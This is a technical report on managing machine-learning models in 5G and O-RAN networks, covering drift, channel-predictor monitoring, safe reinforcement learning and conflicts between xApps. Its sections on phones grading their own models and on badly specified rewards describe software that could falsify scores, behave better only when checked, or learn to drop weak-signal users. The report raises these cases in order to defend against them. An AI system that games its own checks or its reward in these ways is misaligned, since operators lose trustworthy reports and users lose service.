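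Larger models forget in a less obvious way. The same parameters may help to forecast both commuter traffic and football crowds, so adjustments that improve one forecast can make the other much worse. Suppose an operator retrains the model on 14 days of data from the summer break, which include no matches. The new model may pass every test on recent data and still forecast the traffic of an empty stadium for the first match of the season.

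Keeping some old data in the training set reduces this risk, and LEAF does so to a degree. Another option is to keep old models. *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks* (2022) describes a prototype for recurring drift, in which phones with three patterns of behaviour appeared periodically. The paper tests the prototype with and without persistent memory. Persistent memory should help whenever an earlier pattern returns, but it requires storage and a way to recognise which pattern has returned.

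*Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) avoids retraining by correcting the output. A PID controller, a standard device in industrial control, adds three terms to the next forecast:

$$\text{correction} = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{i \le t} e_i + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here e is the measured value minus the forecast. The first term reacts to the latest error, the sum removes a persistent bias, and the last term responds to whether the error is growing or shrinking. The constants K set the strength of each term. Correcting forecasts this way takes much less computation than retraining, and it suits drift that affects only a few cells. The model's parameters do not change, so nothing it learned earlier is lost. However, the sum retains past errors. After a long lockdown it would contain a large negative correction, which would push forecasts down for a while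 after people had gone back to work.

### The life cycle of a channel predictor

All of these methods depend on knowing how accurate the forecasts were. A channel predictor gets this information within milliseconds, so it is a good test of how closely a network can supervise a model. According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025), a 5G phone typically sends a CSI report every 40 to 160 milliseconds. The predictor estimates the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead.

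Life-cycle management covers such a model from training to withdrawal. In its study of AI on the radio link, 3GPP divides this work into five blocks: data collection, training, storage, inference (running the model) and management.

To collect training data, the phone measures reference signals, which are known patterns that the base station transmits. 3GPP's *38.300* specifies that the phone can ask to collect data if the base station allows such requests, and that the base station can end the collection at any time. 3GPP also has a procedure for collecting training data on the network's side, but limits it to beam management, so the operator cannot use it to build its own dataset for channel prediction.

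The data are then used to train the model. Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, who worked on 3GPP's specifications for AI management, describe a sequence of checks. The trainer compares the model's performance on training data with its performance on separate validation data, and retrains it if the difference is too large. The model is then tested on further data, and the operator can choose to try it in an emulated network as well. A storage block holds the approved version along with earlier ones. The phone runs the predictor and sends its predictions to the base station.

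Management receives evidence of the model's performance and decides what to do next. Sometimes it should keep the model. Huang and colleagues point out that a weak signal makes predictions less accurate even if the model still describes the channel correctly, and a new model would not strengthen the signal. If the streets have changed gradually, an update may be enough. They say this update can be a package of a few kilobytes that adjusts only a small part of the model.

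For recurring drift, it makes more sense to switch to a stored model that suits the current conditions, such as one trained on fast-moving phones. Huang and colleagues suggest using statistics of the input data to choose the model. A rollback restores an earlier version of the same model and is the natural response when an update has made things worse. In a fallback, the network stops using AI and returns to conventional CSI reports. This gives up the benefit of prediction, but engineers know how the conventional method behaves, so it is the safest choice after a sudden change that nobody understands yet.

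### Scoring a predicted beam

A base station aims a beam by giving each antenna a weight, which sets the strength and timing of its signal. The list of weights is a vector. If w is the best vector for the real channel and ŵ the vector that follows from the prediction, their similarity is

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\hat{w}^{H} w|^2}{\|\hat{w}\|^2\,\|w\|^2}$$

The weights are complex numbers, and the H means the first vector is transposed and its entries replaced by their complex conjugates. The numerator measures how much the vectors overlap, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors describe the same beam, and 0 means they do not overlap. 3GPP calls this measure the squared generalised cosine similarity.

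For two real vectors of length 1 that are 30 degrees apart, the score is the square of cos 30°, or 0.75. In the simplest case, with one data stream and one receiving antenna, this means the phone receives 75 percent of the power that the best beam would have delivered, a loss of about 1.2 decibels. This loss might hardly affect a single phone, but the error matters more when a base station serves several phones at once on the same frequency, because the station needs accurate weights to keep their signals apart.

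Suppose the operator sets the lowest acceptable score at 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. The prediction above fails. One failure might be due to a passing lorry, so Huang and colleagues describe a rule under which the phone raises an alarm only after N checks in a row have failed. If the checks come every T milliseconds and a model suddenly stops working, the delay is

$$(N-1)\,T \;\le\; \text{delay} \;\le\; N\,T$$

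plus the time needed to send the report. The range arises because the failure can begin just before a check or just after one. With N = 5 and a check every 40 milliseconds, the alarm comes after 160 to 200 milliseconds. With a check every 160 milliseconds it takes 640 to 800, and a tram at 50 kilometres an hour covers up to 11 metres in that time.

A larger N reduces false alarms. If a healthy model fails one check in ten at random, a rule with N = 1 raises a false alarm every 1.6 seconds on average at the slower rate. With N = 5, the average is almost five hours. In practice, failed checks tend to cluster, for example while a tram is in a tunnel, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

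The rule takes much longer to detect a model that has only partly failed. If the model fails half its checks at random, it takes an average of 62 checks to fail five in a row, or about ten seconds at the slower rate. A model that repeatedly fails four checks and then passes one would never trigger the alarm. An operator could catch such cases by also tracking the average score, if it receives the scores.

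### Flags, scores and full measurements

Huang and colleagues describe three ways for the phone to report its results. It can send a single bit when the rule has detected a failure, send both the predicted and measured channels so that the base station can calculate the score, or calculate the score itself and send a rounded value. Sending full measurements requires by far the most data. With 32 antennas and 8 bits for each of the two parts of a complex weight, an uncompressed vector takes 512 bits, and the phone may need to send one for each of several frequency bands.

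| Report | Approximate cost | What the base station can check |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit flag | 1 bit | Whether the phone reports a failure, but not how bad it is |
| Full measurements | Hundreds of bits or more | The calculation of the score, but not whether the phone's measurements are genuine |
| Rounded score | 8 bits in Huang and colleagues' example | Trends, differences between phones and its own threshold, but not the calculation |

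Huang and colleagues expect full measurements to serve mainly for debugging. More frequent checks also use radio capacity, which the predictor was partly meant to save.

They write in their survey that either the phone or the base station can run the channel predictor, but 3GPP supports only predictors on the phone. Their example also uses an 8-bit score, whereas in 3GPP's *TS 38.214* (2025) the phone rounds each score to 4 bits. The lowest value covers everything up to 0.3, and above that the steps are 0.05 wide. For the prediction in their example, the phone would report a score between 0.70 and 0.75.

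The clause of TS 38.214 on monitoring channel prediction has no one-bit flag, threshold or rule about N failures. A base station could still apply such a rule to the scores it receives, and the delays calculated above would be the same. There is more support for full measurements, because 3GPP's *38.300* allows a base station monitoring a model on the phone to ask for either measurements or calculated results. That text concerns beam management, but 3GPP applies similar principles to channel prediction.

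The specification goes further than the survey in having the phone report two scores for each parallel data stream, which comes to 32 bits for up to four streams, according to 3GPP's *Session notes for 8.1 Maintenance on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2025). One score compares the prediction with the later measurement. The other uses the last measurement available before the prediction, apparently to show how well the base station would have done with that measurement alone. Comparing the two would help with the problem of the weak signal. If both scores are low, the channel may be too difficult for any method. If the old measurement beats the prediction, the model is doing harm and the base station should fall back.

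3GPP corrected these agreed rules at a meeting in February 2026. Its *Session Notes of AI 8.1* (2026) record that monitoring had been impossible when the phone predicted the channel for only one future moment. The meeting also corrected a parameter that had different names in two specifications.

Procedures for updating models and rolling them back are less settled than the scores. Huang and colleagues describe them as part of 3GPP's management specifications, but the monitoring clause in 38.300 only assigns "management decisions" to the base station and does not list the options. 3GPP's *TR 28.908* (2024), a study of AI management, presents "potential requirements" and "possible solutions", and a draft update to the radio study mentions requirements for switching and fallback that 3GPP "can" consider. Rollback also requires agreement on how to identify model versions, and in December 2025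 a draft of 3GPP's *TR 22.850* (2025) was still comparing how working groups identify models.

The survey is also too optimistic about CSI compression, in which a model on the phone compresses the channel description and another in the base station reconstructs it. Huang and colleagues present the approved project as including a full set of procedures for pairing, monitoring and fallback. But a 3GPP document from February 2026 still listed pairing and monitoring among what remained to be specified.

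### When the phone grades its own model

If the phone sends a flag or a score, the base station has to trust the phone's assessment of its own predictor. A phone with faulty or dishonest software could report high scores for bad predictions, and the base station would keep using those predictions. The phone's owner would get a worse connection, and other users might too, because wrong weights can make one phone's signal interfere with another's. The company that makes the predictor also has a commercial reason to prefer high scores.

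False low scores would cause an unnecessary fallback. The base station would then have to work with older channel information or ask for more frequent reports, which take up capacity. One phone could do little damage, but a faulty software update for a popular phone could affect a whole city on the same day. The harm could last longer if the low scores also led to a model update. Huang and colleagues describe a process in which recent monitoring data help retrain part of the model, so false measurements could poison it. These risks follow from how the reports work, but neither the survey nor the 3GPP texts describe an experiment with a phone that sends false reports.

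A phone can also legitimately stop using a model. Under 3GPP's *38.300*, it reports to the base station which AI functions currently apply and can ask to release one that does not. The base station cannot easily tell a genuine request from a false one, although a sudden wave of requests from one type of phone would stand out.

Requesting reports at random would not solve the problem, because in TS 38.214 the request for a monitoring report has to reach the phone before the phone starts the measurements for that prediction. The reason is probably practical, since the phone has to keep the prediction until it can be compared with the real channel. But the advance notice would let software designed to cheat use a slower, more accurate method for the predictions that will be checked and a faster, less accurate one for the rest.

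Full measurements would let the base station detect a wrong calculation, but the phone could falsify the measurements too. The base station could check more reliably by measuring the channel itself, using sounding signals that the phone transmits. Huang and colleagues include these signals among the possible sources of correct answers. Where both directions of the link share a frequency, the base station can estimate the downlink channel from the uplink signal and compare the estimate with a prediction that the phone has already sent. If it checked one report in a hundred at random, it would check each phone about every 16 seconds at the slower reporting rate.

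The uplink and downlink channels never match perfectly, because the transmitting and receiving circuits differ, so the base station would have to allow for some disagreement. Software that falsifies its scores could also distort the sounding signal, although its own user might then get a badly aimed beam. The comparison is even less reliable where uplink and downlink use different frequencies. In that case, the base station could look for phones that report excellent scores but need unusually many retransmissions. This evidence is weaker, because interference can cause retransmissions even when the prediction is right.

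## Learning by trial on a live network: finding the safe settings of a cloud radio network

Traffic forecasters and channel predictors learn mostly from measurements that the network collects anyway. A controller that uses reinforcement learning has to create some of its own data by changing settings. Suppose an xApp has always moved phones to a neighbouring cell when the two loads differed by more than 3 megabits a second. Its records cannot show whether a threshold of 1 would work better or would send phones back and forth between the cells. To find out, the xApp has to try the lower threshold, and if the trial goes badly, people in those cells will have calls dropped.

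A simple learner might choose a random setting in 5 percent of its decisions. At one decision a second, that is 4,320 random settings a day in each cell. ETSI's *TS 128 105* (2025), the European edition of 3GPP's specification for managing AI, calls for a controlled range of settings within which the learner may experiment, and for fallback actions such as returning to the previous step, switching to a method without reinforcement learning, or ending the learning. Draft requirements that 3GPP discussed in 2024 would let the operator specify the range, but someone would still have to find out which settings to include.

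Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, propose a way to learn a cloud radio network's safe region while the network is running. The safe region is the set of settings under which the network meets all its service limits with at least a chosen probability. Much of a base station's processing in such a network runs as software on shared servers, so an operator can change the processor time, memory and bandwidth this software gets at any moment.

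### Observing before trying

Causal Online Learning starts by observing the network without intervening. Records of normal operation can be misleading because operators choose settings to suit conditions such as traffic. Suppose traffic is heavy half of the time, and an operator gives a base station two processor cores in 90 percent of heavy periods but only 10 percent of light ones. The table shows how often the base station meets its delay limit.

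| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Average in the records | Average corrected for traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Two cores | 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 87.5% |

In the records, one core looks better than two and would pass a required safety level of 80 percent. It looks good only because the base station usually had one core when there was little to do. The correction weights light and heavy traffic by how common they are overall:

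$$P(\text{limit met} \mid do(c)) = \sum_w P(\text{limit met} \mid c, w)\,P(w)$$

Here c is the number of cores and w is the traffic level. The expression do(c) means that the operator sets c deliberately, regardless of the traffic.

The method needs a causal graph to identify which variables to correct for. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Hammar and colleagues drew a graph with 220 variables and 367 arrows from their knowledge of the network's configuration. They then tested some of the independence relations that the graph implies and found no contradiction in their measurements. This supports the graph, but the tests could have missed a wrong arrow.

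The corrected estimates give an initial safe region. Gaussian process regression extends these estimates to settings the network has not yet used, assuming that similar settings have similar effects. For each setting, it produces an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near settings with plenty of data and grows with distance from them.

### A margin for uncertainty

Suppose a service has a latency limit of 20 milliseconds. A cautious rule could add two standard deviations s to the predicted latency m and allow a trial only if the total stays within the limit:

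$$m + 2s \le 20$$

A setting with a predicted latency of 14 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2 passes, because 14 + 2×2 = 18. A setting with a predicted latency of 15 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 4 fails, because 15 + 2×4 = 23, even though 15 is well within the limit. If the errors are normally distributed, the first setting has about a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and the second about 11 percent.

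The network can now try the 14-millisecond setting, and the result reduces the uncertainty about similar settings. If the standard deviation of the 15-millisecond setting fell from 4 to 2, its total would be 19 and the network could try it too. The safe region grows step by step from settings with plenty of data towards those with little.

Hammar and colleagues apply the margin to the probability of meeting all the limits, instead of to latency. A setting u passes if

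$$m(u) - \kappa(u) \ge \delta$$

where m is now the estimated probability, κ the margin and δ the required safety level. With δ = 0.8, a setting with an estimate of 0.9 passes if the margin is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.15. Among the settings that pass, the method tries the one with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, since that trial should teach it the most for the money. The published procedure has one gap. It builds the initial region from the estimates alone, without the margin, so the very first trial has less protection than the later ones.

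### The guarantee and its assumptions

Hammar and colleagues prove that the estimated region Ŝ lies entirely inside the true safe region S with at least a chosen confidence α:

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S) \ge \alpha$$

The main tests used an α of 0.7 and a δ of 0.8. This means that, with at least 70 percent confidence, every setting in the estimated region would meet the limits at least 80 percent of the time. By itself, the guarantee implies only that a single trial has at least a 56 percent chance (0.7 × 0.8) of meeting the limits. Real trials can go much better, but an operator told that a method is "provably safe" should ask for both numbers.

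The proof also rests on several assumptions. The causal graph must be right, and the network must not change while the method is learning. The samples must be independent of one another, which is doubtful for measurements taken seconds apart in the same cell. The true probability of meeting the limits must vary smoothly with the settings, and someone must know an upper bound B on how rough it can be. Under these assumptions, the margin is

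$$\kappa = s\,\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma\,\ln^3\!\big(t/(1-\alpha)\big)}$$

where t counts the observations and γ measures how much they could reveal. Hammar and colleagues write that setting α to 1 would prevent all unsafe trials but might slow the learning. By their own formula it would stop the learning, because the logarithm becomes infinite and no setting with any uncertainty can pass. The margin is very wide even at α = 0.7. With ten observations and γ = 1, it is more than 100 standard deviations. An operator that used a margin of two, as in the latency example, would learn far faster, but the proof would not cover it.

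### Two tasks on a testbed

The testbed ran four 5G base stations, their core network and the phones as software on two servers. Virtual links replaced the radio, so the trials involved no signal fading or outside interference. Before any trials, Hammar and colleagues collected 168 hours of measurements in 15-second windows. Because they varied some settings during that week, including the processor allocations and the threshold for moving phones between cells, the measurements were much more informative than a week of observation with fixed settings would be.

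In one task, the method had to find processor allocations that kept throughput above 5 megabits a second and power below 95 watts for five minutes. It could assign each unit 0.3 to 3 cores, but the earlier measurements covered only 0.6 to 1 core. It needed several unsafe trials to explore the rest of the range, and the initial causal estimates made little difference.

In the other task, traffic steering, the method had to find load thresholds that kept jitter, the variation in packet delay, below 3.75 milliseconds. The week of measurements had covered every threshold from 0 to 5, and the method needed almost no unsafe trials. It learned the safe region about ten times more efficiently than a version without the causal estimates. The paper's abstract presents this as a gain over state-of-the-art methods for safe learning, but the testbed comparison included only weakened versions of the same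 method.

Each run had a cost budget of 100 units. Changing a resource such as processor time used 1 unit, and changing anything else used 0.1. The researchers chose these amounts, which do not measure harm to users. A bad steering threshold might disturb more calls than a small cut in processor time, although trying it used a tenth as much of the budget.

Hammar and colleagues compared their method with constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward while keeping a separately measured quantity within a limit. They made this comparison only in a simulation, in which edge servers had to answer requests within 50 milliseconds. The table gives the average number of unsafe trials before each method settled.

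| Method | Steady conditions | Changing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Online Learning | 6 | 20 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 60,342 | 23,412 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63,272 | 64,293 |

The gap is very large, but the two reinforcement learning methods were looking for a good way to control the servers, not for a map of all safe settings. Hammar and colleagues did not run them on the testbed, because 60,000 trials of 15 seconds each would take 250 hours. That is not much longer than the week of monitoring they did carry out, but on a live network customers would have spent those hours under unsafe settings.

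### Changing the reward or correcting the action

Another approach keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and makes the reward more sensitive to risk. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (2023) does this with a reward that rises as latency falls. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tested whether such a reward is enough. Its controller decides ten times a second how to divide a base station's capacity among virtual reality games, video and voice calls. The network was simulated, but the gaming traffic came from recordings of real games.

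For a single service, their reward can be written as

$$r = 0.5\,(1-b) + \frac{0.5}{1+e^{\,c\,(l-l_0)}}$$

where b is the share of capacity used, l the average latency, l₀ the latency limit and c the steepness of the penalty. Suppose the limit is 10 milliseconds and c is 1. An allocation that uses 80 percent of the capacity and achieves 8 milliseconds scores 0.54. An allocation that uses 20 percent and achieves 10.5 milliseconds scores 0.59, so the learner will prefer the one that breaks the limit. In the simulations, the algorithm that relied on the reward alone used the least capacity, but its long-term latency exceeded the limit in every type of scenario.

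Constrained reinforcement learning avoids mixing the two aims in one fixed sum. A common version puts a price λ on exceeding the limit and adjusts it during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - \text{limit}\big)$$

The penalty rises while the average cost is above the limit, so the learner has to break the limit for a while before the penalty can correct its behaviour. In Nagib and colleagues' tests, a method of this type prevented violations well only in conditions similar to its training conditions, and it adapted too slowly when traffic or the latency limit changed.

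Their own system checks each decision before it reaches the network. A separate model predicts the latency a proposed allocation would cause. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the system replaces the proposal with the closest allocation that the model predicts to be safe, a step known as projection. Suppose the learner proposes 30 percent of capacity for games, 40 for video and 20 for voice. The model predicts that games will be too slow under this split, but fast enough under either 45/35/20 or 60/20/20. The system picks 45/35/20 because it changes the proposal less.

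This reduced violations of the latency limit by up to 93 percent compared with the other methods. The weak point is the latency prediction, which had a typical error of 4.4 milliseconds over latencies from 0 to 50 milliseconds. The limit was 10 milliseconds in some tests and 5 in others, and the system leaves no margin for this error. If it added two typical errors to each prediction, as in the rule for the 20-millisecond service, only allocations with a predicted latency below about 1.2 milliseconds would pass the 10-millisecond limit, and none would pass the 5-millisecond one. Nagib and colleagues report that a perfect predictor would have done only slightly better, so the errors near the limit may have been smaller than average. But the system did worse when they tightened the limit, and they suspect that prediction error was the cause. The published procedure also doesn't cover an overloaded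 cell in which no allocation would meet the limit.

*FAROS* (2026) describes a shield that stops a learner from taking risky actions when service is poor or risk is high. The paper notes that a rate of zero forbidden actions means the shield enforced its rules, but does not make the network formally safe. The thresholds in those rules are quantiles of data. One marks the worst 35 percent of predicted service quality as poor, which may be stricter or looser than what a customer's contract requires.

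### Training before live use

O-RAN's workflow requires developers to train and validate every model off-line before an operator deploys it, according to *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020). Learning algorithms usually start from random values, so an untrained controller would at first make more or less random decisions and could cause an outage. *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* (2022) describes the same requirement and adds that operators may then fine-tune the model on live data. *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a set of informal notes on the specification, explicitly applies the rule to reinforcement learning. The notes also allow the near-real-time RIC to request a rollback if on-line learning makes a model much worse.

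3GPP is more restrictive. ETSI's text states that the current release does not support on-line reinforcement learning, and Nokia's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026), an amendment proposed in February, leaves that sentence in place. The specification also gives a good reason for caution: a model that learns directly on the network may go into use without separate testing or emulation.

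Off-line training followed by small on-line adjustments therefore best fits the current O-RAN rules. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inRAN*, tested this approach over the air with one base station and one phone modem. They first trained ten small models on 250 measurements and used the disagreement between the models to measure uncertainty. The controller then chose the smallest capacity that should let at least 70 percent of image-recognition requests finish within 500 milliseconds. It added a margin for uncertainty to the predicted latency and updated the models after every round. To limit forgetting, the training penalised changes to parameters that had mattered for earlier data.

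Under changing conditions, the controller met the target in 278 of 300 rounds (92.67 percent). A fixed table of earlier measurements met it in 77.33 percent and an older learning method in 55.67 percent. This is good evidence that careful on-line learning can beat a frozen model, but 22 rounds still failed, and a successful round could contain up to 30 percent late responses. The controller was also slow. In a longer test, each round took about 25 seconds of computing, mostly for retraining, while an xApp has at most one second to act. Zhao and colleagues expect graphics processors to reduce this to a few seconds.

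The paper's formula for the margin appears to be wrong because it multiplies by the variance, where the normal distribution requires the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is below 1 in the model's units, this makes the margin too small. The controller also adjusts its latency threshold according to recent results, which may have compensated for the error.

### Drift, missing limits and wrong rewards

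A probabilistic guarantee becomes less reliable as the network changes after the trials, because the proof behind Causal Online Learning assumes that the network stays the same. In the simulation with changing conditions, the load kept rising and the true safe region shrank. The method made 20 unsafe trials, compared with 6 in the steady simulation, and its estimated safe region covered 12 percent of all settings, compared with 48 percent. Hammar and colleagues list the same 80 percent confidence for both simulations, although their proof covers only the steady one. A setting that was safe on a quiet Sunday night may fail on Monday evening. An operator could learn separate regions for different traffic levels, and repeat some trials near the edge of the region after a software update or a large change in demand.

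Greater confidence that a setting meets its limits does not protect against harms those limits leave out. In the steering task, the only limit was on jitter. The stated aim was to even out the load without too many handovers, but a threshold so high that phones hardly ever changed cells might keep jitter low while one cell stayed crowded. The processor task had limits on throughput and power but none on delay, so a setting could meet both and still make emergency calls slow to connect. Operators can add limits, but each one shrinks the safe region and requires a measurement that the network may not collect. A simpler precaution is to forbid trials in certain places and at certain times, such as around a hospital or during a major public event.

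A badly specified reward is harder to notice, because the learner's score keeps improving. Nagib and colleagues' system scores a gaming service by the average latency of its users. Suppose the limit is 10 milliseconds, nine players have a latency of 6 milliseconds, and a tenth, with a weak signal, has 40. The average is 9.4 milliseconds, so the service meets the limit even though one player cannot play. If that player gives up and disconnects, the average falls to 6 milliseconds and the reward goes up. The controller in this system only divides capacity between services, so it could not disconnect a particular player. A controller that also decided which phones could stay connected might learn to drop the ones with the weakest signal.

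The operator could prevent this by counting lost connections as failures and by setting a limit for the worst-served users as well as for the average. It could also track a few measurements outside the reward, such as complaints or repeated attempts to connect, and stop the learning if they get worse while the reward improves. But according to ETSI's text, 3GPP does not standardise rewards, so an operator that buys a learning controller may have to ask the vendor what the reward measures.

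## Two controllers that undo each other's work: conflicts between network applications

Each learning controller described so far ran alone on the network. An O-RAN network can run several at once, often from vendors that have never tested their products together. Two applications can each do their job correctly and still make the network perform worse, even though neither is malicious.

### Three kinds of conflict

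The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind the design, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. In a direct conflict, two applications change the same setting. In an example from *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), a power-saving application sets a base station's transmit power to 3 dBm, or 2 milliwatts. An application that tries to prevent failed handovers then sets it to 50 dBm, or 100 watts.

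In an indirect conflict, the applications change different settings that affect the same measured quantity. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) describes a load balancer that changes an offset, so that when phones compare signals, they treat a cell as stronger or weaker than it is. A handover application changes how much stronger a new cell must be, and for how long, before a phone switches to it. These settings all move the boundary between cells, so each application alters the handovers that the other manages.

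An implicit conflict is a side effect that nobody has modelled. In an example from *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), phones move to another cell, where many of them get a weak signal and handovers fail more often. The paper also criticizes the Alliance's definitions for making indirect and implicit conflicts hard to tell apart, and researchers do distinguish them in different ways. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by whether anyone can observe the link between the settings, so a conflict stops being implicit once someone has measured it. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different typical case, in which each application respects its own limits but together they exceed a hidden limit of the whole system.

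### A cycle between two cells

Suppose cells A and B each have 100 blocks of radio capacity. Phones near A need 70 blocks and phones near B need 30. A power-saving application checks once a minute and switches off any cell that uses fewer than 35 blocks. A load balancer checks every second and switches a neighbouring cell back on when demand in a cell exceeds 100 blocks.

| Step | What happens | Demand in A | Demand in B |
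|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cells are on | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | The power-saving application switches off B. Its phones connect to A from farther away, so they need 45 blocks instead of 30 | 115 | off |
| 3 | The load balancer switches B back on, and its phones return | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | B is below 35 again, so the power-saving application switches it off | 115 | off |

During the overload, each phone gets about 87 percent of the capacity it needs. Both applications followed their rules, since B was lightly used and A was overloaded. The network would be stable if a few of A's phones moved to B, because B would then use more than 35 blocks and stay on. But the load balancer doesn't move them, because A's normal demand of 70 is too low to trigger it.

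Load balancing can also create the lightly used cell. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) describes a two-cell case in which a load balancer brings one cell below the switch-off threshold, and switching that cell off then overloads the other. The paper also reports simulations of seven small cells with 100 phones. Two applications with simple fixed rules reversed between 67 and 89 percent of their switch-offs within six minutes. The share was highest under the most lenient service limit, where the applications also switched cells off most often. The reversals also wasted energy, because every change of state uses some in the paper's power model.

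### Profiling applications in a sandbox

PACIFISTA, developed at Northeastern University with Deutsche Telekom, is designed to predict conflicts before an operator installs an application. It runs each application in a sandbox, an isolated test network, under varied conditions, such as different numbers of phones or patterns of movement. The resulting profile records how often the application chose each value of a setting and how the network performed. The researchers used a radio emulator with one base station and six phones, and collected at least 3,000 samples per application for each type of service.

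PACIFISTA then builds graphs with arrows from applications to the settings they change, and from settings to the measurements that depend on them. A setting with arrows from two applications indicates a direct conflict. If two applications affect one measurement through different settings, the conflict is indirect or implicit. A separate graph covers settings that affect each other, such as a base station's power switch and transmit power.

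The graphs show only that two applications could conflict. To estimate how badly, PACIFISTA compares their profiles using two distances:

$$D_{\text{K-S}} = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|, \qquad D_{\text{INT}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\int |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|\,dx}$$

Here F(x) is the share of samples in which a value is x or lower, and L is the range of possible values. Suppose one application always gives a service 10 of 50 blocks and another always gives it 20. The first distance is 1, its maximum, and stays at 1 if the other application gives 40 instead. The second distance rises from 0.45 to 0.77, so it is a better guide to severity. PACIFISTA averages the second distance over the measurements that matter to the operator to give a severity index between 0 and 1.

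Brach del Prever and colleagues report these changes for mobile broadband, relative to one application running alone:

| Pair of applications | Severity | Capacity assigned | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar allocations | 0.21 | −8.6% | −16.4% |
| Very different allocations | 0.59 | −25.9% | −31.8% |

Each application drew a random allocation around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds and had no goal. The smaller loss, 16.4 percent, therefore comes from applications that behave similarly, although the paper presents it as the result of a conflict between applications with similar goals. The size of the larger loss is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper says median throughput fell by about half for the same pair. The further apart the two averages were, the more widely the allocation swung.

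The study included three applications trained with reinforcement learning towards a shared goal. Two of them divided capacity between services and produced very similar throughput, with a first distance of 0.14. The distance was 0.46 when one of the pair controlled only the order in which phones were served. This suggests that a shared goal helps, but the comparison used separate profiles and does not measure any loss from running the applications together.

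A conflict can also benefit another service. In the pair with similar allocations, the low-latency service received 51 percent more capacity and its queue shrank by 84 percent. The operator therefore has to choose which measurements count and how much conflict to tolerate. At a tolerance of 0.25, PACIFISTA would let the reference application run alongside only one of the four others. At 0.5, the application could run alongside any one of three.

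*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of network performance, which PACIFISTA's severity index does not provide. The method mixes the applications' profiles according to how often each application acts. If one acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the faster one gets five sixths of the weight. In tests with a power-saving and a throughput application, the predicted throughput was close to the measured throughput, but the predicted allocation was much less accurate when the power-saving application was the faster one. That application always left enough capacity to meet demand and made small adjustments, so the network rarely reached the low allocations in its profile. The method assumes that an application behaves much the same alongside others as it does alone, and the researchers warn that it may be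 less accurate when applications react strongly to each other.

Some conflicts appear only under conditions missing from the sandbox tests, such as an unusual pattern of movement. Fang and colleagues search for these conditions using records of each application running alone. They train several models of the network and give less weight to scenarios on which the models disagree, since an apparent conflict there may be a modelling error. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of scenarios was about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with at most 0.34 for other search methods. The method can therefore help an operator choose which joint tests to run, but it cannot replace them.

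### When the applications keep learning

Learning makes conflicts harder to predict because each application's actions change the data the others learn from. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) demonstrated this with programs that learn to forward packets. One program earned lower and less steady rewards when another learned alongside it than when it learned alone. Lu and colleagues expect the same problem, called non-stationarity, when several xApps and rApps share a network.

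Suppose a power-saving application learns that switching off a cell at night does no harm, because a load balancer quickly spreads the affected phones over the neighbouring cells. The load balancer later learns to make fewer handovers and moves the phones more slowly. The power-saving policy is now wrong, although that application has not changed. If the power-saving application then learns to leave the cell on, the data the load balancer learns from change again.

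A sandbox profile therefore goes out of date when an application updates itself. PACIFISTA's graphs may still be correct, because the application controls the same settings, but the record of how it uses them no longer applies. PACIFISTA profiles each application only once, when an operator adds it to the catalogue. Each batch of measurements in the 2026 study took at least ten minutes, so an application that retrained every 15 minutes would change before an operator with one testbed had profiled it under two conditions. The profiles of other applications may go out of date too, if they react to the one that changed. An operator could allow updates only at fixed times and profile every new version first, but this would give up much of the benefit of on-line learning.

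### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give one application priority. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) tested this in a simulation with a handover application and a load balancer. Giving the handover application priority cut handovers by more than 7 percent, but the load balancer could no longer relieve crowded base stations when the two conflicted. With the priorities reversed, blocked calls fell by more than 7 percent and the handover application lost some of its control. A compromise can work better than giving either application priority. In the conflict over transmit power, an intermediate value delivered more data per unit of energy than always using the power-saving application's setting. But finding that value requires predicting how each possible setting would affect both applications.

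Applications can also send each other advance notice of their actions. In *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing by O-RAN RIC* (2024), a power-saving rApp notifies a traffic-steering xApp which cells it is about to switch off, so that the xApp can move phones to other cells first. This protects the phones' connections, but a neighbouring cell that receives them could still overload.

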